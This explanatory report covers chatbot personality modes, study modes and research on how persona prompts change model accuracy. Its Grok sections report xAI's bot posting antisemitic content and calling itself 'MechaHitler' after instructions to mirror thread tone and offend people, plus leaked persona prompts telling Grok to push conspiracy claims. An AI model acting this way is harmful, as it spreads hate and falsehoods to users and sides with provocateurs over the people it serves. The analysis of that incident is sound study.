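The same documentation shows how a style could affect competence. A custom style can omit Claude Code's built-in software engineering instructions, but Anthropic advises this only when the tool is not being used for software. Omitting them while coding would remove guidance written for that task.

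### Gemini's custom assistants

Google's chatbot, Gemini, lets users build their own assistants, called Gems, and supplies some ready-made ones. Google's *Get started with Gems in Gemini Apps* describes them as customised versions of Gemini for repetitive tasks or for "deep expertise in new areas". Google suggests covering four areas in a Gem's instructions: persona, task, context and format. Users can also upload files, according to Google's *Use Gems in Gemini Apps*.

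Switching to a Gem may therefore change several things at once. If a company builds a Gem with the persona of a patient payroll clerk and uploads its staff handbook, the Gem will probably answer questions about parental leave better than plain Gemini. The improvement may come entirely from access to the handbook, with no contribution from the persona. To measure the persona's effect, the company would have to delete only the description of the clerk and keep the file and the task the same.

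Google does not say in its instructions for Gems whether selecting one changes the model or the temperature. It does say that Gems don't work in Gemini Live, the app's mode for spoken conversation.

Google may be replacing Gems with skills, as Anthropic is replacing styles. AI Toolbox's *Gemini Gems Are Now Skills* (2026), a guide from a company that sells a browser extension, says that old Gem instructions now go into a skill, and that users should describe when the skill applies because Gemini can choose skills by itself. Chrome Story's *How to Create a Custom Gem in the Gemini App (Free)* (2026) still described Gems in July, so the change may have come later or reached only some users. If AI Toolbox is right, a persona written for one purpose could take effect in another conversation without the user selecting it.

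### Alexa+ personality styles

In 2026, Amazon gave Alexa+, the version of its voice assistant built on large language models, its first three styles: Brief, Chill and Sweet. GeekWire's *Pick Alexa's personality* reports that when asked how things were going, Alexa+ answered "All systems operational" in Brief and "all systems are in harmony" in Chill. These replies differ only in wording, but a reply to a greeting contains little else that could differ.

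Amazon has since added Sassy, which uses sarcasm and occasional censored swearing. Amazon says the four styles adapt Alexa's tone without changing its capabilities. It builds each style from five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humour. Directness runs from diplomatic to blunt, and a diplomatic answer can easily leave out an unwelcome point. Amazon calls Sweet "your biggest cheerleader", but its examples are a greeting and a weather report, which don't show whether an encouraging style leads to wrong answers. A better test would be to ask Sweet whether to lend money to an unreliable friend.

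Amazon does not explain how it implements the styles. It says that creating them took more than "changing a few words" and required a system that understands the nuances of communication, which could mean a longer prompt, extra training or a separate step that rewrites each answer. Of these, a rewriting step would best preserve the content, because the model could generate its answer before the style was applied. Amazon also says that Alexa+ runs on several language models, so a style could in principle affect which model replies.

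Amazon does place extra restrictions on one style, Sassy. It is unavailable when the company's children's service is on, and adults must pass additional security checks to activate it. Users set styles separately for each device, so a household could have Sweet in the kitchen and Sassy in the living room. If Amazon's claim is correct, both devices should give the same advice about the friend.

### Grok's personas

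xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes weaker promises about its chatbot, Grok. In a set of answers for consumers, xAI (2025) tells users that they control how Grok responds by choosing personas and by their own words. It warns that asking for an "unhinged" Grok may produce replies that are objectionable, inappropriate and offensive. Users can select Unhinged as a personality in the app's voice settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays*. Grok still had companions with different personas in 2026, as Coursera's *What Is Grok?* describes.

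Grok's website exposed some of its persona prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* quotes one that casts the model as "a crazy conspiracist" who watches conspiracy videos, is suspicious of everything, and would be called a lunatic by most people, "but you sincerely believe you are correct". Another exposed passage instructs the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Because these instructions specify beliefs, the persona should be expected to change more than style. The model may only be playing a part, but a user who takes its claims seriously hears the same false statements either way.

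*Grok Personas*, a third-party summary of leaked prompts, describes six other characters, including a comedian, a loyal friend, a homework helper and a medical adviser called "Not a Doctor". It says that each has its own system prompt and that several, including the homework helper and the medical adviser, can search the web. The comedian is not listed as having search. If it gave worse answers about recent events, the lack of search would be a more obvious explanation than its comic persona.

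Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok in default, Kids and Conspiracy modes with accounts representing teenagers. It rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". The rating also covers image generation, content moderation and age checks, so it doesn't measure the effect of any one persona.

The table sets out what each company has disclosed, with gaps filled from press reports and leaked prompts where the entry says so.

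| Product | Instructions | Temperature | Model | Tools or files | What the maker says stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat tones (2023) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Creative and Precise used GPT-4; Balanced used a mix | Press coverage linked image generation to Creative | Not disclosed |
| Copilot's Real Talk (withdrawn 2026) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Used memory, according to a reporter | Not disclosed |
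| Claude's styles and skills | Changed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | For Claude Code, what the model knows |
| Gemini's Gems | Changed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Users can add files; no Gemini Live | Not disclosed |
| Alexa+ styles | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Capabilities |
| Grok's personas | Separate prompts, according to leaks | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Search for some personas, according to leaks | Not disclosed |

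### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

People on X, Musk's social network, can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a set of written instructions, several of which were about tone.

xAI had attributed Grok's behaviour to its prompt before. In May the bot had repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI made the prompt public afterwards. The company keeps the prompts for both the chat assistant and the bot in a repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

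xAI edited the published instructions over the 4 July weekend. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted a new line telling the bot not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The line applied only to well-substantiated claims. Another addition told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which led users to complain of a shift to the right, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, described.

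xAI's later statement, which *Groks instructies* reproduces, blames a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some code upstream of the bot. The update unexpectedly added a set of retired instructions to the ones that the bot was already using. xAI noticed the undesirable replies the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m., so the instructions had been live for roughly 16 hours. It said that no other service using its models was affected.

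The retired instructions mixed tone with content. They described the bot as "maximally based and truth seeking" ("based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions), and they told it to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media. They also told it to make jokes when appropriate, leave out links and citations, and say when it was guessing. xAI held three of the lines responsible:

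- The bot tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the "tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating the original post.

Of the three lines xAI blamed, only the one about offending people gives the bot much permission to say objectionable things. The other two could appear in an ordinary style guide. xAI did not blame the line about distrusting the media, although that line looks more likely to alter the bot's conclusions. If the company is right, instructions about tone helped change what the bot asserted.

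xAI's explanation of how this happened is plausible. Earlier posts in a thread are part of the context from which the model generates its reply. The company said that the instruction to follow their tone led the bot to prioritise agreement with them over refusing an unsavoury request, and that the bot reinforced hateful leanings already in the thread. In a thread full of slurs, the tone consists partly of what people are saying, so a model that imitates it closely will make similar claims. A preset like ChatGPT's Cynical carries less of this particular risk because it supplies one fixed tone, whereas the Grok instruction let strangers supply it.

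Hostile users can also draw a bot into such statements without this instruction. Microsoft withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after users on Twitter (now X) baited it into racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours.

#### How far xAI's explanation goes

xAI said that it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, a tester removes one part of a system and checks whether the behaviour changes. Here, the company would have replayed the threads that produced the offensive posts, deleted one instruction at a time and looked for the deletions that stopped them.

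The company did not publish the number of runs, the rate of offensive replies under each version or the effect of each line alone. Those details matter because instructions can work together. If the bot became offensive only when it had both permission to offend and an order to copy the tone, removing either line would stop the behaviour. Testers who removed one line at a time would then identify both as causes, even though neither would have caused it alone. Testers who removed only the retired lines could also miss a contribution from the published ones.

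Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, preserved the passage in which xAI names the three lines. Before xAI released the passage, his best guess was that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were to blame. He later noted that the line about offending people was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. Outsiders who read the GitHub repository would have been studying an incomplete prompt, and they still have to rely on xAI to know what the bot received.

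The timing partly supports xAI's account. The line permitting politically incorrect claims had been in the published prompt since about 6 July, but the worst posts followed the update late on 7 July. However, xAI's later edits suggest that this line also worried the company. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that xAI removed the line from Grok 3's prompt after the antisemitic posts, while the prompt for the newer Grok 4 contained a similar one. xAI may have removed the line as a precaution, or because it thought the line had contributed to the problem.

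xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The fact that its other services were unaffected does suggest that the model needed something in the bot's context to behave this way. It doesn't show that any model would have done the same. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, and that xAI's approach to safety must have been looser. Bicking offered no side-by-side test, and the claim about other models is probably too strong. But the underlying point is sound, because a reply depends on both the weights and the instructions. Czopek likewise concluded that Grok's training and the material it drew on probably played a role.

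The company said it deleted the retired instructions, reworked the system, and tested it with simulations of the posts and threads that had caused trouble. It also added monitoring and more checks before release. According to the statement, its usual process already included testing the bot's prompt against the range of personas found on X. Those tests evidently did not catch the extra lines that the code update introduced.

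Two of the three lines that xAI blamed were about style, so the incident is relevant to the claim that style instructions don't affect the substance of a chatbot's answers. It doesn't show that selecting a sarcastic or friendly mode makes a chatbot extremist, because no user chose these instructions from a menu and few people tagging the bot could have known about them.

The New York Times put questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions and found independent evidence that xAI's prompt edits changed Grok's assertions, though these were instructions about content. After the edit of 6 July, Grok said that the left had been associated with more political violence since 2016, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, most strongly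 on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, which suggests that its training limited the prompt's effect.

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts, and web search results in its context soon affected its character too. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. When they asked what it thought about a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions first. xAI responded on 15 July by adding instructions for the model to rely on its own analysis and not to trust outside sources about its identity.

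## Study modes, questions and curiosity

Companies usually promise that a personality will change only a chatbot's tone, but they promise that a study mode will change how the chatbot behaves. Instead of giving students answers, it should get them to work the answers out. Anthropic introduced a learning mode for Claude in April 2025, followed by OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT in July and Google's Guided Learning for Gemini in August.

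### Prompted and trained modes

OpenAI explained in *Introducing study mode* (2025) that the mode runs on custom system instructions, which the company wrote with teachers, scientists and experts in teaching. The instructions call for Socratic questions, which lead a person towards an answer, as well as hints and quizzes with feedback. Willison (2025) tried several ways of extracting the instructions and got the same text each time, so he thinks it is genuine.

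OpenAI chose a prompt for study mode because it could revise one quickly, and accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. In its current guide, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI still warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and does not say whether that training has happened.

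Claude's learning mode also started as a prompt. In *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025), Anthropic gave examples of questions Claude would ask, such as "How would you approach this problem?" The mode was at first only for universities, but Anthropic added it to the style menu for everyone in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic takes on OpenAI and Google with new Claude AI features* reported that the mode used modified system prompts and no fine-tuning. In Claude Code, the new prompt left out the usual instructions about efficiency, and the tool paused partway through a task so the developer could write some of the code. VentureBeat also quotes Anthropic admitting inconsistent behaviour, but the quotation matches OpenAI's announcement from the month before almost word for word, so it is probably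 a misattribution.

Google also fine-tuned a family of models for teaching, called LearnLM, and built their abilities into Gemini 2.5. Heymans (2025) explained in *Guided Learning in Gemini* that better prompting alone "wasn't enough to create a meaningful learning tool". An earlier Gem called Learning Coach also used LearnLM, according to Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively*.

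But Google put this training into Gemini as a whole, so switching on Guided Learning may do little more than add instructions. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) describes all three companies' modes as prompt engineering. It also reports that the LearnLM team stopped training one teaching style and began training Gemini to follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer writes, partly because ideal tutoring was hard to define. If Guided Learning only adds instructions, comparing Gemini with and without it would miss any effect of the training, which is present in both cases.

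### One equation, two ways

The table compares two invented chatbot responses to a student who asks for help with 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. One is an ordinary reply, and the other is a study-mode conversation in which the student makes a common mistake.

| Step | Ordinary reply | Study mode |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the bracket | The model writes 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 | The model asks the student to expand it. The student writes 3x − 2, and the model asks what 3 × (−2) is |
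| Solve for x | The model subtracts 2x and adds 6 to get x = 11 | The model suggests getting every x on one side, and the student finds x = 11 |
| Check | The model may put 11 into both sides and get 27 | The model asks the student to put 11 into both sides, and the student gets 27 |

The mathematics is the same in both columns, but the model behaves very differently. In study mode it withholds the next line, gives a hint, waits, and prompts the student to check the work. The exchange also shows that the student forgot to multiply the second term. After the ordinary reply, the student could accept the solution without noticing this mistake and repeat it in an exam.

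The difference in conduct could still affect competence. Suppose the student works alone for a while and then gives the answer x = 7, which follows from the slip. As with a concise mode, the model has less written working to rely on, so it may miss the error unless it solved the equation in its reasoning text. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often ChatGPT makes mathematical errors with study mode on and off.

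A student may still be able to get the answer on request. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) found a "Show me the answer" option that let teenagers skip the tutoring. Parents can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in study mode, but testers found that a teenager could leave the mode by deleting "@study" from the message box.

### When a question shows curiosity

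A chatbot can sound curious without trying to find anything out. Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, therefore counted a reply as curious if it asked at least one question that sought information. In one of their examples, a user remarks that football matches in Brazil have unique social rituals. A reply that asks about popular traditions counts as curious, but one that begins "I'm intrigued by" and then describes the chanting and dancing does not, because it only gives information.

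*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, counting questions that invite the user to explore, for instance by examining an assumption, looking for a cause or imagining another person's view. "What assumptions are you making?" counts, but "What format should I use?" doesn't, because it only helps the model finish the task. The test is sensible for studying whether chatbots make people think, but less suited to judging whether a model is seeking information, since the model may need to know the format and have no use for the assumptions.

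Comparisons of personality modes work better with a stricter definition of curiosity, under which a model behaves curiously if it asks for relevant information it lacks and then uses the answer. A researcher can test whether the model uses the answer by replaying a conversation with two different answers from the user. If the model continues in the same way after both, the question made no difference.

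Clarifying questions, such as those OpenAI says ChatGPT's Friendly preset will ask, should pass this test. If the model asks whether the student has learned to expand brackets, it should give an explanation after a "no" and a hint after a "yes".

A teaching question is meant to make the student work out something, such as 3 × (−2), that the model can work out itself. The student's answer may still show what the student understands, which the model could not have worked out alone. Whether the question shows curiosity as well as good teaching depends on whether the model adjusts to a wrong answer or carries on with its script.

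"Would you like me to continue?" often serves neither purpose. It can be a courtesy when the next part is long, and the user's answer determines whether the model goes on. But if a model adds such a question to every complete answer, it mainly prolongs the chat, and the model would score high on any measure of curiosity that only counts question marks.

### What researchers have counted

Chatbots can ask more questions than human tutors and still gather less information about the student. Perczel and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of real students and used it to simulate a student in about 100 conversations with each chatbot. They compared these conversations with 80,000 hours of human tutoring. When human tutors asked questions, they averaged 1.5 per turn, while the chatbots typically asked three or four. Nearly all the human tutors checked a student's coding experience before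 starting a project that needed it, but most of the chatbots did so only 50–80% of the time. The chatbots also used 150–300 words per turn, compared with the tutors' 72.

The researchers then tried the three companies' study modes by hand, in dozens of conversations on subjects from Latin to black holes. ChatGPT and Gemini usually asked exactly one question per message, at the end, which suggests that the modes had reduced the number of questions. Claude still asked many. All three tended to offer a choice of about three answers instead of asking an open question, and spent almost no time finding out what the student knew or wanted. When a model did ask about the student's level, the researchers saw little evidence that it used the answer, so those questions were not curious by the stricter definition above.

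These trials were informal, and the researchers published no counts from them. Perczel and Chow also run Polygence, the tutoring company that supplied the transcripts, and their paper argues for training models on such data instead of prompting them. The researchers tried versions from 2025, and later ones may be better.

An earlier tutor helps explain why OpenAI expected inconsistency. Polygence built it in 2024 by prompting GPT-4, and the prompts grew to between 500 and 1,000 words as the team dealt with new situations. GPT-4 could not follow all the instructions. Splitting them into stages of 200–300 words helped, but even the number and placement of questions remained unreliable. Fine-tuning later models on the tutoring transcripts reduced their questions to between one and two per turn. A stronger model might need less help to follow the same prompt.

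De Souza, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI be a Teaching Partner?*, came closer to comparing personas. They wrote three roles for ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, which taught through examples, through explanations and analogies, or by the Socratic method. Between April and July 2025, six judges used each role with each model to work on beginners' exercises in the programming language C, and graded the teaching. The models behaved much alike in the first two roles but differed more in the Socratic one, where the results also depended more on the initial prompt. ChatGPT and Gemini scored higher overall than DeepSeek. The study didn't test the models without a role, so it can't show how much any role changed a model's usual behaviour.

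Borah and colleagues studied far more conversations but did not compare personas. They used an AI judge to classify questions in four public collections of chats, and checked its labels against human labels on 300 examples. Only 17–28% of the questions were curious by their definition. In one collection, people wrote the assistant's replies, and the others come mostly from older models, so the figures may not describe current chatbots.

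In the three collections of real chatbot replies, users showed curiosity in their next message 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more often after a curious question than after an ordinary question in a similar conversation. But in a separate analysis that followed users for five messages, the difference was negative for the first three and only slightly positive by the fifth. The researchers found the late rise encouraging, but it is small enough to be only weak evidence. People who are already interested in a subject may also attract more curious questions, so neither analysis shows that the questions caused the curiosity.

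Users don't necessarily want a more inquisitive chatbot. When the researchers showed 50 people a direct answer, a routine question and a curious question, the participants most often preferred the direct answer, although the curious question was more likely to make them want to continue. The researchers called a question useful if it aroused curiosity, suited the conversation and was neither annoying nor unsafe. The raters agreed that 18 of the curious questions were useful and 39 were not, and did not clearly agree on another 36. Questions worked best for advice, creative work and research, and less well when the user wanted an explanation.

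A small pilot by the same team suggests that explicit instructions can make a model ask more curious questions, but it doesn't show what happens when a prompt merely describes a character as friendly, cynical or curious. No known study counts information-seeking questions across such personalities and a no-persona baseline, let alone checks whether the models use the answers.

### Whether study modes help people learn

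OpenAI says that early evaluation of "tools like Study Mode" has shown promising gains in students' performance. To show that the mode itself caused any gains, a trial would have to give two groups the same model and switch study mode on for only one. As of October 2025, researchers had not yet evaluated these modes systematically in live classrooms, according to *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025).

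Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 don't fill this gap, because they compared access to a tutor with other arrangements, not the same model with and without its teaching instructions. Google DeepMind found that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), but the teachers may have contributed to the gain. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy's practice software produced similar small gains with and without its AI tutor, which students seldom used. Liu and colleagues found that access to a tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

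An earlier experiment with high-school students in Turkey, which Perczel and colleagues cite, comes closer. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for maths practice and others a version instructed to give hints instead of answers. When students then worked without the chatbots, those who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than students who had never had a chatbot, while those who had used the hint version largely avoided this harm. The hint version's prompt also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so the benefit may have come partly from better information.

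## Persona prompts on tests of knowledge and mathematics

Since 2023, researchers have measured whether personas change how many questions a model gets right. Most of the personas tested are job titles, names or short character sketches, so the results apply to presets like ChatGPT's Friendly or Cynical only by analogy. The early results contradicted each other.

### Two early results

Early results showed large gains. In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested role prompts on 12 sets of reasoning problems using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. For mathematics, they told the model that it was an excellent maths teacher and that the user was its student. They let it reply in character several times, chose the most immersive reply and placed that exchange before every question. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra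 problems, rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. A similar teacher role raised accuracy from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that involved joining the last letters of several words.

The second gain seems to come more from writing out the steps than from playing a teacher. Without a role, GPT-3.5 tended to answer immediately with a string of letters, usually the wrong one. In the role, it listed the last letter of each word before joining them. On the three of the 12 sets where the model didn't normally write out its steps, the role added 41 points on average. On the other nine, where it already did, the average gain was about 3 points. Kong and colleagues concluded that role-play acts as an implicit trigger for step-by-step reasoning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question also produced large gains on the three sets, and beat the role on two of them.

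The choice of occupation made little difference. GPT-3.5 scored 60.2% on AQuA when given the role of a mathematician and 59.8% when given the role of a farmer or a police officer, a difference of one question out of 254. Roles that implied incompetence had a larger effect. The model scored 51.6% as a "careless student" and 45.3% as a "math rookie", both below the 53.5% it scored with no role.

In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. In the revised edition, they tested nine open models, whose weights anyone can download. No role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone, and some lowered it. Roles from the question's own field beat roles from other fields by only about 0.4 points.

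For many individual questions, at least one of the 162 roles led to the right answer, so picking the best role for each question afterwards would have raised accuracy considerably. But when the researchers trained software to predict the best role in advance, it did little better than a random choice. Some of the apparent gain is probably luck, since a model whose answers vary between options will give the right one at least once in 162 attempts.

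The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kong and colleagues got their biggest gains when a role prompted the model to show its working on puzzles that need it, whereas many MMLU questions depend mainly on recall. Such a role helps less with models that now write out their reasoning by default.

Any change to a prompt can shift a model's answers, not just adding a persona. To account for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases across all seven models and five sets of questions. Personas therefore seem to affect answers more than ordinary rewording does, though more variation can mean worse or better answers.

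### Experts, names and favourite colours

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) starts with three requirements for how a persona should affect a model. An expert persona should never make the model perform worse. An irrelevant detail, such as a name, should make no difference to its performance. Giving the persona more education or more relevant expertise should raise the model's scores.

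They wrote a measure for each expectation. Let M(p, T) be the model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and let ∅ stand for no persona. The advantage of a persona is its gain over the no-persona baseline:

Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

Robustness is the lowest advantage among a group of irrelevant personas, I:

Rob(I, T) = min Adv(p, T), taken over every p in I

A score of zero means that even the worst of these personas did no harm. The third measure, fidelity, compares the expected ranking of a set of personas with the ranking of their actual scores, using Kendall's τ:

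τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

The study's six education personas, from uneducated to graduate level, form 15 pairs. If the better-educated persona scores higher in 12 pairs and lower in three, τ is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the rankings match exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The researchers applied these measures to nine open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, logic and mathematics. Each persona was a sentence such as "You are an expert in biology" or "Your favorite color is green". One of the models also wrote expert personas for individual questions at three levels of specialisation, such as history, ancient history and Minoan civilisation.

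Expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert, but most of those tasks showed no significant change. The best result came from the 70-billion-weight Llama model, which did not lose accuracy on any task with the tailored experts and gained accuracy on 37% of tasks with the middle level of specialisation. With the narrowest experts, the 27-billion-weight Gemma model lost accuracy on 22% of tasks and gained on half as many.

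The average effects were small. Each step up in specialisation added 0.8 points, each step up in education added 0.7, and each step towards the relevant field added 0.2. The largest Llama and Gemma models' scores often followed roughly the order expected from the personas' education, with worse results when the prompt described someone with little schooling. A user might reasonably consider this good role-play, although it produced more wrong answers.

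The irrelevant details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and on whether the detail was a name or a colour. In the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust. (The names came from several cultures, but personas that spell out an identity are a matter for "Personas in judgement, strategy and action".)

#### How low could the worst score fall by chance?

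The robustness measure is based only on the lowest of several scores, so it will usually be negative even if the personas have no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% under every persona on a task with 500 questions, and its errors under different personas are independent. The standard error of each score (the typical size of its chance variation) is then √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. On average, the lowest of 18 such scores will be about 1.8 standard errors, or 4 points, below the true accuracy.

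The study had 18 irrelevant personas, but it scored the 12 names and the six colours separately. The drops expected by chance are therefore about 3.6 points for names and 2.8 for colours. On the smallest task, a set of 200 logic puzzles, the expected drop for names would be 5.6 points. These estimates are on the high side, since every persona answered the same questions and their errors probably overlapped.

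A drop of almost 30 points is far larger than this calculation could produce, whereas a drop of 3 or 4 points would mean very little. Choosing the worst persona can also inflate the number of significant results. If each of six colours had a 2.5% chance of producing a false loss, the chance of at least one would be 14%, which equals the lowest rate in the study but is too low to explain the 59%.

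It is less clear whether the model got worse at mathematics. The researchers used software that searched for each answer in an expected format, so a persona could lower the score just by changing how the model stated its answer.

They also tried three remedies: telling the model that attributes unrelated to the task should not influence its reasoning, having it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and combining the two. These remedies made the two largest models more robust and preserved the benefit of expert personas, but tended to make the smaller models worse.

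### Longer personas and factual recall

The persona text behind a commercial mode is much longer than a single sentence about a favourite colour. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested the effect of persona length on six models in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote 12 personas, eight experts and four defined by behaviour, such as a critic and a safety monitor. They wrote each one in versions of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest version of the mathematician persona was "You are a mathematician", and the longest listed branches of mathematics and warned against sign errors.

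Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. The researchers used all 14,042 test questions, so chance would typically move a score by only about 0.4 points. However, the three figures appear to come from one model, Qwen2.5 7B. The loss varied in the paper's main results, which cover five of the six models.

| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average persona | Matched expert |
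|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 71.3% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | Not listed | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 64.0% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 51.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

With a matched expert persona, Mistral lost 1.4 points and Llama lost 22. Llama also lost more than 4 points when the researchers emptied its system prompt without adding a persona, so some of the loss may come from removing the usual instructions rather than from the persona.

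Llama's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% or so that a model would get by choosing the same letter every time on a four-option test. The researchers' "expert" persona for that subject was a "genuinely helpful assistant", not a social scientist. With the same persona, Llama's score on miscellaneous subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. An instruction to be helpful is unlikely to have removed Llama's knowledge of economics and psychology, so the prompt may have disrupted how it chose between letters.

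#### Does a persona interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues attribute their results to when a model learns each ability. It learns facts and basic inference during pretraining on large amounts of text, and it learns tone, formatting and when to refuse during later training on instructions. They suggest that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions, which interferes with recall but improves the skills learned in later training.

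The effects of persona length support this idea. Longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, but they also raised refusal rates more. On prompts designed to trick models into answering harmful requests, the shortest safety monitor persona raised the refusal rate by 8.9 points and the longest by 17.7.

The other support comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in eight categories, which an AI judge scores from 1 to 10. Expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.40 for reasoning, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in reasoning to better formatting and the loss in mathematics to weaker recall and logic. But they also list reasoning among the abilities that come from pretraining, so the theory seems partly fitted to the results.

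These differences are also uncertain, because each category has only ten questions. Qwen's coding score fell from 7.40 ± 0.58 to 6.75 ± 1.0, so the ranges overlap heavily. Its extraction score rose by only 0.20 in the main results, but the paper reports a rise of 0.65 elsewhere. Mistral did worse with expert personas in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, where the theory predicts a gain.

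One of Mistral's failures shows how a persona can harm an answer. The model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly reasoned that only one of the 36 outcomes is too low, which gives 35/36. When told to act as a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every calculation, it began by counting "3 + 6 = 9 outcomes" with a total below 3. The judge gave the first reply 9 out of 10 and the second 1.5.

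AI judges can miss this kind of damage. In an early version of the experiment, Mistral rated each of its own answers separately and scored the mathematician's answer higher in 68 of 100 cases. The outside judge gave the persona 6.10 for mathematics, compared with 9.05 for the baseline. Hu and colleagues concluded that Mistral had given higher scores for length and elaborate formatting. The outside judge was also a language model and may have had a milder form of the same bias.

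#### Using the persona only where it helps

Hu and colleagues then built PRISM to keep the gains without the losses. The model writes practice questions for each persona and answers each question with and without the persona. It compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, and counts the persona's answer as better only if it wins both times. The researchers use the winning answers to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that reproduces the persona's behaviour without the prompt.

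A second component, the gate, uses the model's early internal representation of each question to estimate whether the adapter would help. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the adapter switches on. Otherwise, the original model answers alone. On Qwen, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and for 73% to 78% of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76.

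PRISM is a promising way to deliver expertise, but it may not suit a personality that a user has chosen. Someone who selects a sarcastic mode expects sarcasm in factual answers too, and PRISM protects those answers largely by leaving the persona out. The researchers tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and the gate's final accuracy was 68.8%.

### Where the persona goes and how the test reads the answer

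A persona's position in the prompt can matter, as can its length. Hu and colleagues found that Llama, which its developer trained heavily to follow system prompts, gained more and lost less from a persona in the system prompt than from one in the user's message. Position made little difference to Qwen or to Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral. Zheng and colleagues found that models did slightly better when told whom they were talking to than when told who they were.

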